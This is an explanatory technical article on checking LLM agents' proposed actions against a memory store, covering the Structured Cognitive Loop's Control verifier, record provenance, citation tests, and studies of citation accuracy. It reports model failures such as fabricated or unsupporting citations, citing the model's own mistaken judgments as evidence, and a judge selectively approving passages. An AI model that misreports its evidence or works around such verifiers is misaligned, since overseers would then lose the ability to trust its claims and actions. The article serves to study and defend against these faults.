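# Checking an LLM agent's decisions against its memory: cited evidence, repeated tool calls and rejected plans

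## How an agent loop works and where the memory check sits

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces text that continues it. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop to carry out a task. The model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the outcome becomes part of the model's next input. Over a long task, an agent can redo work it has already done or act on a fact it never established. Some designs guard against both faults with a separate verifier. Before a step runs, the verifier compares it with a stored record of what has happened so far. The most explicit published design of this kind is the Structured Cognitive Loop (SCL), introduced in *Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Myung Ho Kim, 2025).

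### The parts of an agent

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this being "stateless" in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. Anything the model should take into account must be in the prompt, the text it receives for that call. The context window limits how much text one call can hold.

The model cannot act on the world by itself. When a task needs the temperature in Miami, the model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool, such as get_weather, and its arguments, here "Miami". A program outside the model reads the call, queries the weather service and returns the result as text. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, describes the full cycle as reasoning, calling tools, observing results and updating state, repeated until the task is complete or the run reaches a preset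 limit.

The program can update state in two ways. It can append each result to the prompt, which then grows with every step, or it can write the result to a memory store outside the prompt and show the model a selection from it. The store consists of records, each with its own address. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, compares the store to a written list, which lets a person recognise and use items without having to recall them. The model still has to interpret the records it is shown, and it can misread them.

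### One task, two runs

Scenario A, a small travel task from Kim's experiments, shows the problem. In his example version, the agent must choose San Francisco if it is above 73°F. Otherwise, it must choose Miami if Miami is above 77°F, and New York if not. If the weather tool returned, say, 70°F for San Francisco and 84°F for Miami, the right answer would be Miami.

An SCL run queries each city once, compares the readings with their thresholds and picks Miami. A run in the older ReAct style queries Miami again with the same arguments, loses the reading and picks New York.

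The repeated query was wasteful because nothing relevant had changed. The choice of New York was wrong because it contradicted a reading the agent had already obtained. A stronger model would probably avoid both mistakes on a task this easy, but Kim's point is that the failed agent's design included nothing to catch the model's mistakes before the agent acted on them.

### State in the growing prompt

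Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the older pattern its name, a contraction of "reasoning" and "acting". In their notation the agent receives an observation o_t at step t and chooses an action a_t by a policy π(a_t | c_t). The context c_t is the whole history up to that point:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

ReAct adds free text, which it calls a thought, to the set of possible actions. A thought â_t has no effect outside the model and returns no observation. The agent appends it to the context, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t). Tool outputs and the model's own remarks therefore sit in the same growing list, which is the only state the agent has.

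ReAct improved on earlier methods. Yao and colleagues ran PaLM-540B on a question-answering benchmark and labelled samples of its failed runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none under ReAct. But they also found an error specific to ReAct, in which the model repeats its earlier thoughts and actions and cannot get out of the loop. They counted these cases among reasoning errors, which made up 47% of ReAct's failures against 16% for reasoning without tools, and gave no separate figure for repetition. Those percentages describe a model several generations old, but the structural problem is less dated. Nothing in c_t marks a call as done or a reading as settled, so the model has to work that out again from the list at every step.

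*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in sequential decision tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and found no contribution from interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, a fluent thought about progress in the transcript is poor evidence that the agent is tracking its progress. *VReAct* (2026) adds that the total amount of text the model processes grows with the square of the number of steps, because every turn resubmits all the earlier ones. Late in a task, most of that text concerns steps that are finished or that failed. *VReAct* proposes a controller that controls the memory stores and writes to them only after a check has returned a verdict. The accompanying pilot did not implement those stores, so it did not test this part of the design.

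### A loop in which the model only proposes

SCL moves the state out of the prompt and gives the model no direct access to tools. The abstract of a later extended revision of the paper describes this division of labour as "the model proposes, structure decides". The five modules are Retrieval, which gathers what the task needs; Cognition, the language model; Control, the verifier; Action, which runs the tools; and Memory, the store.

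Cognition works under the metaprompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to cite records and avoid redundant calls. Cognition outputs a structured proposal containing an action, its arguments, and a "because" field with the addresses of the records meant to justify the action. The fixed format lets Control test the proposal with ordinary code.

Kim gives the loop as a few lines of pseudocode that repeat until a termination flag becomes true. In Scenario A, with the readings assumed above and both temperatures already in the store, one pass runs as follows.

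1. MEM.read() copies the current state out of the store: the goal, the thresholds, 70°F for San Francisco and 84°F for Miami.
2. COGNITION.propose(state) hands that state to the model, which proposes Miami and cites the record of the Miami temperature.
3. CONTROL.evaluate(proposal, state) checks the preconditions and looks for duplicates. Control receives the same copy of the state that the model received, so it judges the proposal on the information the model had.
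4. If Control approves, ACTION.execute(decision.action) carries out the step. The argument comes from Control's decision, so no text from the model reaches a tool without passing through Control.
5. MEM.write(result) stores the outcome, where the next pass will find it. If Control has deferred the proposal or has a question about it, the loop adds notes to the store instead.
6. CONTROL.check_termination(MEM) decides whether to stop, for instance because the agent has met the goal or used up its budget. The model may suggest that the task is complete, but it cannot end the loop.

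The sketch has no branch for a plain refusal. If Control doesn't approve, defer or query a proposal, the store doesn't change, and the model receives the same state on the next pass. The model may well make the same proposal again, and then only the budget stops the loop.

Kim's account of Retrieval also differs between papers. In the first paper, Retrieval opens every pass. In *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Kim (2025) draws it as a single preparatory step before a repeating cycle of the other four modules, although elsewhere in that paper Retrieval refreshes the evidence on each pass. The check works under either arrangement, as long as Control has access to an up-to-date store.

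### Two questions with opposite answers

Control checks the store to answer two questions from Kim's second paper: do stored data support this claim, and has the agent already made this query? A proposal is good only if the store contains the data it cites and doesn't already contain the data its call would fetch.

Scenario A shows how the answers change as the store fills. At first the store holds no temperatures, so the agent may query Miami but may not make a decision for it. Once the reading of 84°F is stored, the decision has its evidence and another query would be a repeat. If that record were lost, Control would block a sound decision for lack of evidence and allow a needless second query.

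This check would have stopped the failed run at its second Miami query. The choice of New York is harder to catch, because the model could cite the real Miami record and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A verifier would detect the error only if it compared 84 with 77 itself.

The second paper implements the two questions as two conditional statements in code. One rejects any proposal whose list of evidence references is empty, and the other rejects any call whose result is already in memory. As printed, the citation check is weaker than the question it implements, because a proposal that cites a made-up reference would pass it.

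A strict citation rule also raises a problem at the start of a task, when there is little to cite. In Kim's trace of a three-city version of the travel task, Control passes the first weather query with the comment that a citation is present, although the store holds no weather data yet. The trace does not show the citation. The most likely candidate is the task record from the preparatory step, which lists the readings needed and the temperature threshold. Any design that requires evidence for every proposal needs either a starting record like this or an exemption for calls made to gather evidence.

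The two questions also don't determine whether the task requires a step. In another walk-through in the first paper, the instruction gives one action if two cities are hot, another if one is, another if none is, and a drawing of the weather "otherwise". The "otherwise" case can never arise, but Control still approves a drawing of Miami's weather as an optional extra. The call passes on both questions because it rests on a stored reading and repeats no earlier call. SCL makes a separate comparison with the original instruction before it terminates, but only after the drawing has been made.

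### Why the check runs before the action, and in code

*Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026), an extension of ReAct, keeps a stack of subgoals and verifies them when a subgoal becomes active, after a failure, or after a material change of state. It improved success over plain ReAct-style acting on three benchmarks with three models. Removing either the verification or the diagnosis of failures lowered performance, in several settings to below that of ReAct. Backtracking in this design revises the plan but does not undo executed actions. SCL runs its check before every execution, the only point at which a verifier can prevent an irreversible action that might do harm, such as a payment.

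The verifier could be a second language model, or the same model asked to check its own work. Nguyen argues in *VerAct* against this for safety constraints such as medication limits and spending thresholds. In his experiments, verification by a language model degraded performance by 41%, mostly because the model got confused about time and made arithmetic errors, whereas a symbolic verifier reached 80.1% success with no constraint violations. Code is best at testing conditions like limits and thresholds, so the result carries over well to checking whether an identical call is already in the store. It applies less to checking whether a retrieved paragraph supports a claim, which code cannot easily decide.

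A check that runs on every pass also has to be fast. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tested a guard that looks up earlier actions in a store, with a fixed time limit for memory in each turn. With the store in the same process as the agent, the guard let through no redundant actions. The average number of redundant actions rose to between 1.4 and 1.6 with 15 milliseconds of added delay, and to 7.2 out of 12 with 110 milliseconds, when no lookup fitted within the limit. The effect depends on the limit chosen for the experiment, and an agent that can wait a tenth of a second would avoid it. But any verifier that skips its lookup when short of time gives no protection, however good the store is.

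### Expert systems and cognitive architectures

Most of these parts are older than language models. Kim compares SCL with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program MYCIN. Those systems had a knowledge base of rules, a working memory for the facts of the case, an inference engine that applied the rules to the facts, and an explanation facility that showed the user the reasoning. In SCL, Memory replaces the working memory, and the log of proposals and decisions replaces the explanation facility. Two modules share the work of the inference engine. The language model draws the conclusions, and Control determines which of them take effect. Kim claims a "structural resonance" with expert systems but not direct descent. Expert systems' rules were laborious to write by hand and failed outside narrow domains, and SCL uses the language model to supply the flexibility they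 lacked. Their working memory held temporary facts and was often empty at the next session, while SCL keeps its memory as an audit trail and tests proposals against it.

Sumers and colleagues trace another origin, in production systems, where each rule pairs a precondition with an action. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. Soar, a long-lived research architecture built on such rules, compares their preconditions with its working memory in every decision cycle, ranks the candidate actions and carries out the best one. SCL's rule of "no action without preconditions" belongs to the same tradition, but in SCL a language model proposes the candidate actions.

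The term "working memory" has since acquired two meanings. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) compares the context window to human working memory, and long-term storage outside the model to episodic memory. Sumers and colleagues use the term for a data structure that persists between model calls and from which the program assembles each prompt. SCL's store of current observations is working memory in their sense.

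The CoALA framework divides each cycle of a language agent into planning and execution. During planning, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them and either selects one or rejects them all and proposes again. The CoALA paper describes ReAct as an agent that proposes and then acts, with no evaluation or selection in between. This description carries some weight because Shunyu Yao is an author of both papers. SCL puts Control between proposing and acting, though Control does a narrower job than CoALA allows for. Evaluation in CoALA gives each candidate a value so that the agent can pick the best. Control accepts or rejects a proposal by checking it against the records, so it can accept an action that is well supported and not a repeat, but still worse than an alternative the model never proposed.

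## Writing records that can serve as evidence

Control compares each proposal with the stored records, so a badly written record can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a weather service returns 28°C for Miami and the agent stores only the number 28. Miami then falls below a threshold of 77°F and counts as cold, although 28°C is about 82°F. Kim describes a similar error, in which a prompt-based agent overlooks a difference in units and applies the wrong threshold to a reading. In SCL, the Action module normalises every result before Memory stores it, and each record is "time-stamped, typed, and addressable".

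### What a record has to hold

The table lists what a verifier needs from the record of a tool result. The last column shows how fully the Miami reading in Kim's example memory provides each item.

| Field | What the verifier uses it for | Miami reading in Kim's example |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Finding the record that a proposal cites | obs.Miami.temp_f |
| Type | Telling a tool result from a conclusion | Implied by its place under "observations" |
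| Value and unit | Comparing the reading with a threshold | 82, with °F in the field name |
| Source tool | Knowing what produced the value | get_weather |
| Arguments | Recognising the same call later | "Miami", used as the key |
| Time | Judging whether the value is still current | 12:03 |
| Step | Putting events in order | Absent |

Kim's address identifies a place in the store, not an individual reading. If the agent checked Miami again and got 79°F, the new value would presumably replace the old one at the same address. A judgment based on 82°F would then point to a reading that didn't exist when the model made the judgment. Giving each reading its own identifier avoids this. Even without one, the judgment in Kim's example repeats the value it relied on, so code could detect the mismatch. SCL also saves a snapshot of the store on every cycle, so a reviewer could recover the old value.

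The missing step number matters because the times are only precise to the minute. The judgment, the booking and the postponed drawing in the example are all stamped 12:04, so the times alone don't give their order.

### Kim's example memory, field by field

The example comes from the walk-through with the optional weather drawing. San Francisco is at 68°F and Miami at 82°F, and a city counts as hot above 77°F. The agent books a flight if either city is hot and sends an email if neither is. The printed memory has seven fields and shows what was stored after the agent booked the flight but before it made the drawing.

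The goal field is "Choose destination based on temperature thresholds", and the constraints field contains only the number 77. Neither includes the rule that connects the temperatures to the actions. A verifier with nothing else to read could confirm that Miami is hot but not that flying there is the right response. The store therefore also needs the user's exact instruction.

The **observations** are the two temperature readings, each with its source and time.

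The **judgments** field has one entry, "Only Miami is hot", which cites Miami's 82°F as evidence. That reading shows that Miami is hot, but the word "only" depends on San Francisco's 68°F, which the entry doesn't cite.

The flight booking appears under **approved actions**, with its argument, status and confirmation code, ABC123. The booking tool returned the code, so it is good evidence that the booking went through. The entry doesn't link to the judgment behind it. It is the only entry there, although Control also approved two weather calls, which appear only through their results.

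The **pending** field holds the task of drawing Miami's weather, which Control put off until the booking was confirmed, and the **termination** field is set to "not ready". Both fields record the program's own decisions, so a proposal could cite them as evidence of what the agent still has to do, but not as evidence about the weather.

### Who writes the record

The most important property of a record is who or what wrote it. A tool wrapper is code that runs the tool and stores the result. The model has no part in this, so the stored reading can contradict the model. But the model writes judgments itself. If it misread the temperatures and stored "Neither city is hot", it could cite that judgment on the next pass as its reason for sending the email. The citation would lead to a real record, but the claim's only support would be the model's own mistake.

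The same thing can happen through a tool. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, give the example of an agent that consults a "risk expert", a second language model wrapped as a tool. When the expert replies that the task is high risk, the program files the reply as a tool result, just as it would file the output of a database query. The agent then relies on the reply as an observation, even though it is the second model's judgment.

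Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into three classes to prevent this. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting or filtering, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new claims. Unlike the first two, a generator cannot supply observations, whatever channel its output arrives through.

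The paper also offers a theorem about systems that treat agent and tool outputs as interchangeable, accept every tool result as an observation, and let model-written statements influence which claims they accept. It argues that circular justification is inevitable in such systems, and that a stronger expert model doesn't help because it still adds no observation. The paper has no experiments, and the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's practical value lies in its remedy, which is to record the class of the tool along with its output.

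In Kim's example, the judgment "Only Miami is hot" could serve as evidence if code wrote it after comparing 68 and 82 with 77, because the record would then be a computation from two observations. If the model writes the same sentence, it is a claim that still needs checking. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is also a computation, so normalising a reading doesn't weaken it as evidence.

The classes are harder to apply to tools that return text. A web search may give good evidence that a page contains a sentence but poor evidence that the sentence is true. Some useful readings, such as a description of a photograph, can only come from a model. A store can keep such a description if it marks the text as model-written and links to the original photograph, so that a verifier or a person can check it.

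### The Grounding Principle

Kim (2026), in *Epistemic Architecture of Accountable Artificial Agents*, proposes a rule against circular support called the Grounding Principle. It fixes what the agent may rely on at the start of each turn, before the model begins to reason. Material can enter that basis in three ways:

- **Memory fact:** a tool observed it.
- **Human judgment:** a person with the authority to decide supplied or approved it.
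- **Gated retrieval:** it is a passage from a document collection that passed a test for use as evidence.

Gated retrieval has three stages. The system gathers a wide pool of candidate passages, a language model assesses each one, and only the approved passages reach the model that writes the answer. Kim calls these stages Horizon, Warrant and Commitment, and finds the same sequence in tool use and human judgment. He would also apply them to any other kind of input for which a designer can specify all three.

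The principle prevents circular evidence within a turn. If the model writes "Neither city is hot" halfway through, it can't use that sentence as evidence before the turn ends, because the sentence wasn't in the basis at the start. But the example memory in Kim's first paper stores judgments alongside observations, and if the agent loads both as facts, the model can use the mistaken sentence as evidence in the next turn. The store therefore has to keep judgments separate from observations, and only tool observations can count as memory facts.

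Each of the three routes also leaves the model some influence. A tool may contain a language model, as the risk expert does, so the first route also needs Romanchuk and Bondar's classes. A person who approves a claim after reading only the model's summary adds little independent support. In gated retrieval, the model can't invent the passage, but the model that assesses the candidates can approve a passage that suits a claim and discard one that contradicts it. The Grounding Principle stops the model from citing its own words, but a model can still influence which evidence is chosen.

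*Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that gated retrieval that stays stable over several rounds had "remained elusive". Earlier internal versions controlled retrieval with pattern matching and domain-specific dictionaries, and developers kept adding to them as new failures appeared. The preprint proposes using an evidence ledger and a separate judge instead.

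### Failed calls, empty results and missing evidence

Kim's email task shows why an agent's memory should also record calls that return nothing. The agent may send a message only if the recipient is in a contact store. If the recipient is missing, it must write a note to the user who made the request. If the lookup times out and the agent records nothing, its memory on the next pass looks the same as if it had never tried. If it instead records the timeout as "no such contact", it sends the user a false explanation.

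The record of each tool call needs a status so that the verifier can distinguish between a call the agent never made, one that failed, such as by timing out, and one that succeeded but found no match. Only the last is evidence that the contact store lacks the name. Kim designed SCL to record failures as "first-class events", which lets the loop retry after a delay or try another route. The example memory has no field for failures.

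A store can also represent missing evidence before any call. When an SCL task begins, Control creates a task record with an empty set of observations, and on the first pass it finds that both temperatures are missing. To confirm that nothing relevant is known yet, a verifier must know both that the set is empty and which readings the task requires.

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes ECLoop, a control layer that makes the list of missing evidence explicit. ECLoop works out what evidence a commitment action requires and lets the action proceed only when none of it is missing. Otherwise it postpones the action and adds the missing items to the model's next prompt, up to three times for the same target. In the travel task, a booking would wait until the store held both temperatures. Actions that aren't commitments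 skip the check, so the agent can gather its first evidence without citing any. The method depends on a complete list of requirements, because the check can't detect that evidence is missing if it was never listed.

### What summaries and deletions remove

According to *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), keeping every raw result makes storage grow in step with the length of the interaction, and unlimited growth can harm performance because errors in the store spread to later work. Raw histories of whole runs also include the model's invented facts and failed attempts. Many systems therefore have a model rewrite a finished run as a shorter lesson, which they store as an independent entry.

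Such a lesson may help with the next task, but it is weak evidence of what happened in the last one. If a summary replaces the booking record with "Flight to Miami booked", the agent loses the code ABC123 and may be unable to cancel the flight. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that summaries can drop the exact identifier or date needed for a later action and still score well on general tests of recall.

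Reducing evidence to a number also loses information. Hindsight, a memory system from 2025, attaches a confidence score to each opinion it stores. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) objects that when a score falls, the system can't reconstruct why.

An agent can avoid these losses by shortening what the model sees while keeping the originals elsewhere. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VerMem, a system that does this. It has a long-term memory, an active context that the model works from, and an ordered history of everything that happened in the current task. An item removed from the active context stays in the history, and the model can bring it back later. Each long-term entry records its content, source, status and revisions. An update creates a new version and keeps the old one, and a deletion only hides the entry from ordinary retrieval.

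The model proposes edits to its memory, and VerMem checks each one before applying it. VerMem rejects a new entry without a source, a filter that would remove indispensable evidence, and a summary that would change the meaning of what it replaces. After a rejection, the long-term memory and active context stay unchanged, and the failed edit is added to the history with the reason.

The paper is inconsistent about when evidence counts as lost. In one passage, the rule applies only if the agent can't recover the evidence from long-term memory or the history, which would rarely happen because filtering never changes the history. Another passage rejects any filter that selects protected evidence. A third counts evidence as lost if the agent couldn't reach it within its remaining steps and tokens. The third version suits the model best, because the model can't use a record it can't load into its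 context. A verifier written in code could still read that record directly.

The paper also doesn't explain how VerMem recognises indispensable evidence or a faithful summary in ordinary use. VerMem's training data included labels for the facts needed to answer each question, but new tasks don't have these labels.

### What the VerMem experiments measured

Sun and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, to choose memory edits. They trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. During training, one language-model verifier scored each valid edit for relevance, grounding in evidence, progress and fidelity to its sources. A second scored the completed run on whether the answer followed from the evidence and whether the final memory was consistent. The tests used neither verifier.

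The tests covered HotpotQA and four benchmarks of household tasks, science procedures, planning, and following instructions. The table gives the average of the five scores over three training runs. AgeMem had the highest average of the rival systems. The "no verifier scores" version of VerMem kept the same memory operations and rejection rules as the full version.

| System | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
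|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 28.05 | 43.97 |
| AgeMem | 41.96 | 54.31 |
| VerMem, no verifier scores | 41.76 | 53.64 |
| VerMem | 48.01 | 59.85 |

With both models, the full system scored about six points higher than the version without verifier scores. It scored lower only on planning with Qwen2.5-7B, at 22.06 against 22.41. Both versions reject edits that lose evidence, so the gain comes from the training feedback. No reported comparison removes only the rejection rule, so its contribution is unknown.

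A separate HotpotQA test comes closer to measuring whether the memory keeps the needed evidence. A language model graded the final long-term memory on whether it covered the necessary facts and left out irrelevant ones. The grade was 0.491 when training rewarded only correct answers and 0.673 with the full set of rewards. With the full set, the agent also used 7% fewer tokens, although it made more memory calls. These results cover only memory within a single task, because the experimenters cleared the store after each one. The experiments also didn't test hostile or conflicting records.

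### How far current systems record provenance

Provenance is the information about where a record came from, which for Ding and colleagues comprises the source, the time and any transformation that produced the record. They list preserving it as one of five properties that an agent should maintain whenever it writes, reorganises or deletes stored data. Their survey covers 435 works on agents that keep data between tasks, and they describe it as a map of the field, not a full census. They found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving data than on governing, repairing or removing it.

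The boundaries between types of memory are also weak in LLM agents. Older cognitive architectures such as Soar kept facts and procedures apart and had explicit operations for each. LLM agents use the same names for these types, but Ding and colleagues find that nothing in the running program enforces the separation. A lesson about how to do a task can overwrite a fact, and a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it. A verifier that reads such a store can't rely on the label "observation" unless the program controls which component may write records with that label.

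## Checking that cited records exist and support the claim

The model writes the citations in its own proposals, so a verifier has to treat them as claims that may be wrong. A cited identifier may not match any record. The record may exist but hold a different value, or it may hold the right value but not justify the step. A verifier can test for each of these faults, but the tests that catch more take more work.

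### Five tests of a citation

| Test | What it catches | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: the proposal has a citation | A claim with no stated evidence | An invented identifier | One line of code |
| Resolution: the identifier names a stored record | Invented and mistyped identifiers | A real record that holds another value | One lookup, and a consistent identifier format |
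| Value match: the quoted value equals the stored one | Misquoted or outdated readings | A correct reading that doesn't justify the claim | Typed values, with rules for units and rounding |
| Support: the cited records together justify the claim | Conclusions that go beyond their evidence | A conclusion that an uncited record contradicts | Code for simple comparisons, a model for text |
| Completeness: the citations omit no needed or contrary record | Partial or selective evidence | A fact that neither the store nor the list of requirements contains | A search of the store, and a list of what the claim requires |

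SCL's published code performs only the presence test, on a field called evidence_refs. Kim wants the check to determine whether stored data backs a claim, which would require at least a support test.

A program that checks whether values match has to convert units and allow for rounding. Kim's live travel demonstration compares temperatures in Celsius with a threshold of 40°F, which the model converts to 4.44°C. A program that compared only the digits would reject this correct conversion. So would one that converted the units but didn't allow for rounding, because 40°F is slightly more than 4.44°C.

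### Three citations from Kim's papers

In Kim's example memory, the judgment "Only Miami is hot" cites Miami's 82°F but not San Francisco's 68°F, so it passes the first three tests and fails the support test. The claim is true, but if San Francisco had been at 80°F, the model could have written the same sentence with the same citation and been wrong. A verifier that read only the cited record couldn't distinguish the two cases.

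The missing citation doesn't affect the choice of flight. The instruction is to book Miami if both cities are hot or if only Miami is, so Miami's reading is enough to justify the booking. A support test would therefore pass the booking but fail the sentence, and the designer has to decide which of them the verifier tests. If the store keeps the sentence for later steps to rely on, the verifier needs to test both.

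The audit log in Kim's second paper stores the three weather readings as wx-sanfrancisco-001, wx-miami-001 and wx-atlanta-001, but the final decision cites api:wx-001, api:wx-002 and api:wx-003. Because none of the cited identifiers matches a stored one, a strict resolution check would reject the decision, even though all three readings exist and the choice of San Francisco is correct. The execution trace for the same task uses a third format, made from the tool's name and its arguments. Kim may have shortened the log for print, and the running program may use consistent identifiers.

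The safer remedy is for the program to assign each identifier when it writes the record, show the model the list, and accept only exact copies. Looser matching would work poorly because, if the verifier ignored the prefix and the city name, api:wx-001 would match all three stored readings and the other two citations would match nothing.

In the first step of the same trace, Control approves a weather query before the store holds any weather data. The model gives two reasons for the query: memory contains no reading for San Francisco, and the task needs one. The model can cite the task record for the second reason, but it can't cite any record for the absence of a reading, so the verifier has to search the store.

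In the next step, the model mentions San Francisco's 64°F and proposes to query Miami. Control approves with the comment "Previous evidence referenced". San Francisco's temperature is no reason to query Miami, because the task requires all three readings whatever the first one is. The reference would pass the tests for presence, resolution and value despite being irrelevant to the proposal. Requiring a citation for every step encourages irrelevant citations, because a model with nothing relevant to cite can still cite something else.

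### Testing support with code

When the evidence is a number, ordinary code can check whether it supports the claim. In Kim's example, the reason for the proposal to book the Miami flight is obs.Miami.temp_f>=77, a predicate, meaning an expression that is either true or false. Control can fetch the stored 82 and compare it with 77, which takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time.

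However, the printed predicate doesn't quite match the task, because the instruction defines hot as above 77°F and the predicate also accepts exactly 77°F. At that temperature, Control would approve a booking the instruction doesn't allow.

The mismatch points to a larger weakness. The model writes the predicate, so it also chooses the standard that the evidence has to meet. If it wrote obs.Miami.temp_f>=60, code would confirm the comparison just as readily. Control therefore has to check that the predicate is the right one, as well as that it is true. The simplest way is to build the predicate from the task's stored threshold and let the model supply only the address of the reading. "Only Miami is hot" would then become two comparisons:

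Miami > 77 and San Francisco ≤ 77

Both readings appear in the expression, so the model can't leave one out. But someone has to define in advance what "only" means for this kind of task. Code also doesn't help much when the evidence is a paragraph of text.

### Testing support with a model

An entailment model takes two texts and classifies whether the first supports the second. It can handle paraphrase, which string comparison cannot, and it can be much smaller than the model that runs the agent. It also makes mistakes. On AttributionBench, an earlier benchmark cited in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80% on a measure that gives supported and unsupported cases equal weight. Newer models may well do better.

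An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess the evidence. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but it requires a full model call and may favour long or confident text. The two approaches overlap, since a judge's instructions can be an entailment question.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, built a judge of this kind to find citation errors in deep research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a report with sources. The judge tests one sentence at a time against the material that the agent received:

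1. It extracts every passage from the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. It removes passages that had no citation of their own. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an **uncited output**.
4. It keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these don't support the sentence, the error is **insufficient citations**.

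"Only Miami is hot" would reach the last step. Both readings are in the store with addresses, and together they support the sentence, but it is no longer supported once the judge drops the San Francisco reading. The diagnosis is useful because it distinguishes an incomplete citation from a claim that has no evidence anywhere.

The procedure also uses code to check that every passage the judge extracts appears word for word in the agent's inputs, which prevents the judge from inventing evidence. The judge then only has to interpret the passages.

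To test the judge's reliability, Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences with the same categories. The judge's label matched the human label in 76% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62 between the judge and the final human labels and 0.71 between the annotators. Some disagreements may be about the type of error rather than whether there was one, so agreement on a plain accept or reject could be higher. Even so, a judge with this record would often block good proposals or pass bad ones if its verdict were the only basis for the decision.

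In the evaluation, the experimenters left a sentence out of their results if the judge failed to produce valid passages after several attempts. A live verifier can't skip undecided proposals, so it has to reject them, ask for more evidence or refer them to a person.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarise the quality of citations with two fractions. Citation recall measures how many claims have adequate support:

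citation recall = claims that their cited records fully support ÷ claims that need a citation

Citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful:

citation precision = citations that contribute support to their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose an agent makes four claims after booking the flight, with 77°F as the agreed threshold.

| Claim | Records cited | Fully supported? | Useful citations |
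|---|---|---|---|
| Miami is hot | Miami reading | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| San Francisco is not hot | San Francisco reading, Miami reading | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Only Miami is hot | Miami reading | No | 1 of 1 |
| The flight is booked | None | No | None |

Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are useful, so precision is 75%. Under a stricter definition of precision, a citation counts only if its claim has full support. The third claim's citation then doesn't count, so precision falls to 50%.

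An agent could raise its recall by citing every record for every claim, but a reviewer would then have to work out which records mattered. Reporting precision as well as recall exposes this tactic. If the agent attached the two readings and the booking record to each of the four claims, recall would rise to 100%, but precision would drop to 42% because only 5 of the 12 citations would be useful.

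Neither fraction can replace checking the current proposal. An agent with 95% recall can still book a flight based on one of the unsupported claims. Both fractions also leave out evidence that the agent did not cite, so a claim can count as fully supported even when another record in the store contradicts it.

### How often model citations fail

Measurements from 2026 suggest that models are much better at citing real sources than sources that support their claims. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports with web citations, using 130 queries. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. A language model judged topic and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its support verdicts to calibrate it. The table shows five of the models.

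| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 would have had a perfect score on a resolution check, although fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. Newer models may do better, but the gap between the columns is a good reason to check support as well as resolution.

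The scoring probably makes some citations look worse than they were, because the judge compared each claim with one source at a time. If "Only Miami is hot" cited both temperature readings on separate pages, neither page alone would support it, and both citations could fail. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been intended for all of them. The scoring could also make citations look better than they were, because the judge could pass a claim that was consistent with its source but not supported by it.

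Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of searches and other tool calls an agent could make. When they raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained valid and relevant throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. If they are right, checking whether citations support their claims matters most late in a long task, when the memory store is fullest.

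Made-up sources are less common, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. The paper also notes that tests of support often assume that the cited page exists, and so overestimate reliability. In one such test it cites, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These rates are well above those that Onweller and colleagues found, but the two evaluations covered different systems and scored them differently.

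Sometimes the evidence exists but the citation points to the wrong place. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citations immediately after them. The researchers then looked for support in the response's other citations and in search results the agent had retrieved but not cited. A verifier with access to the whole store could do the same and suggest the right record instead of just rejecting the proposal.

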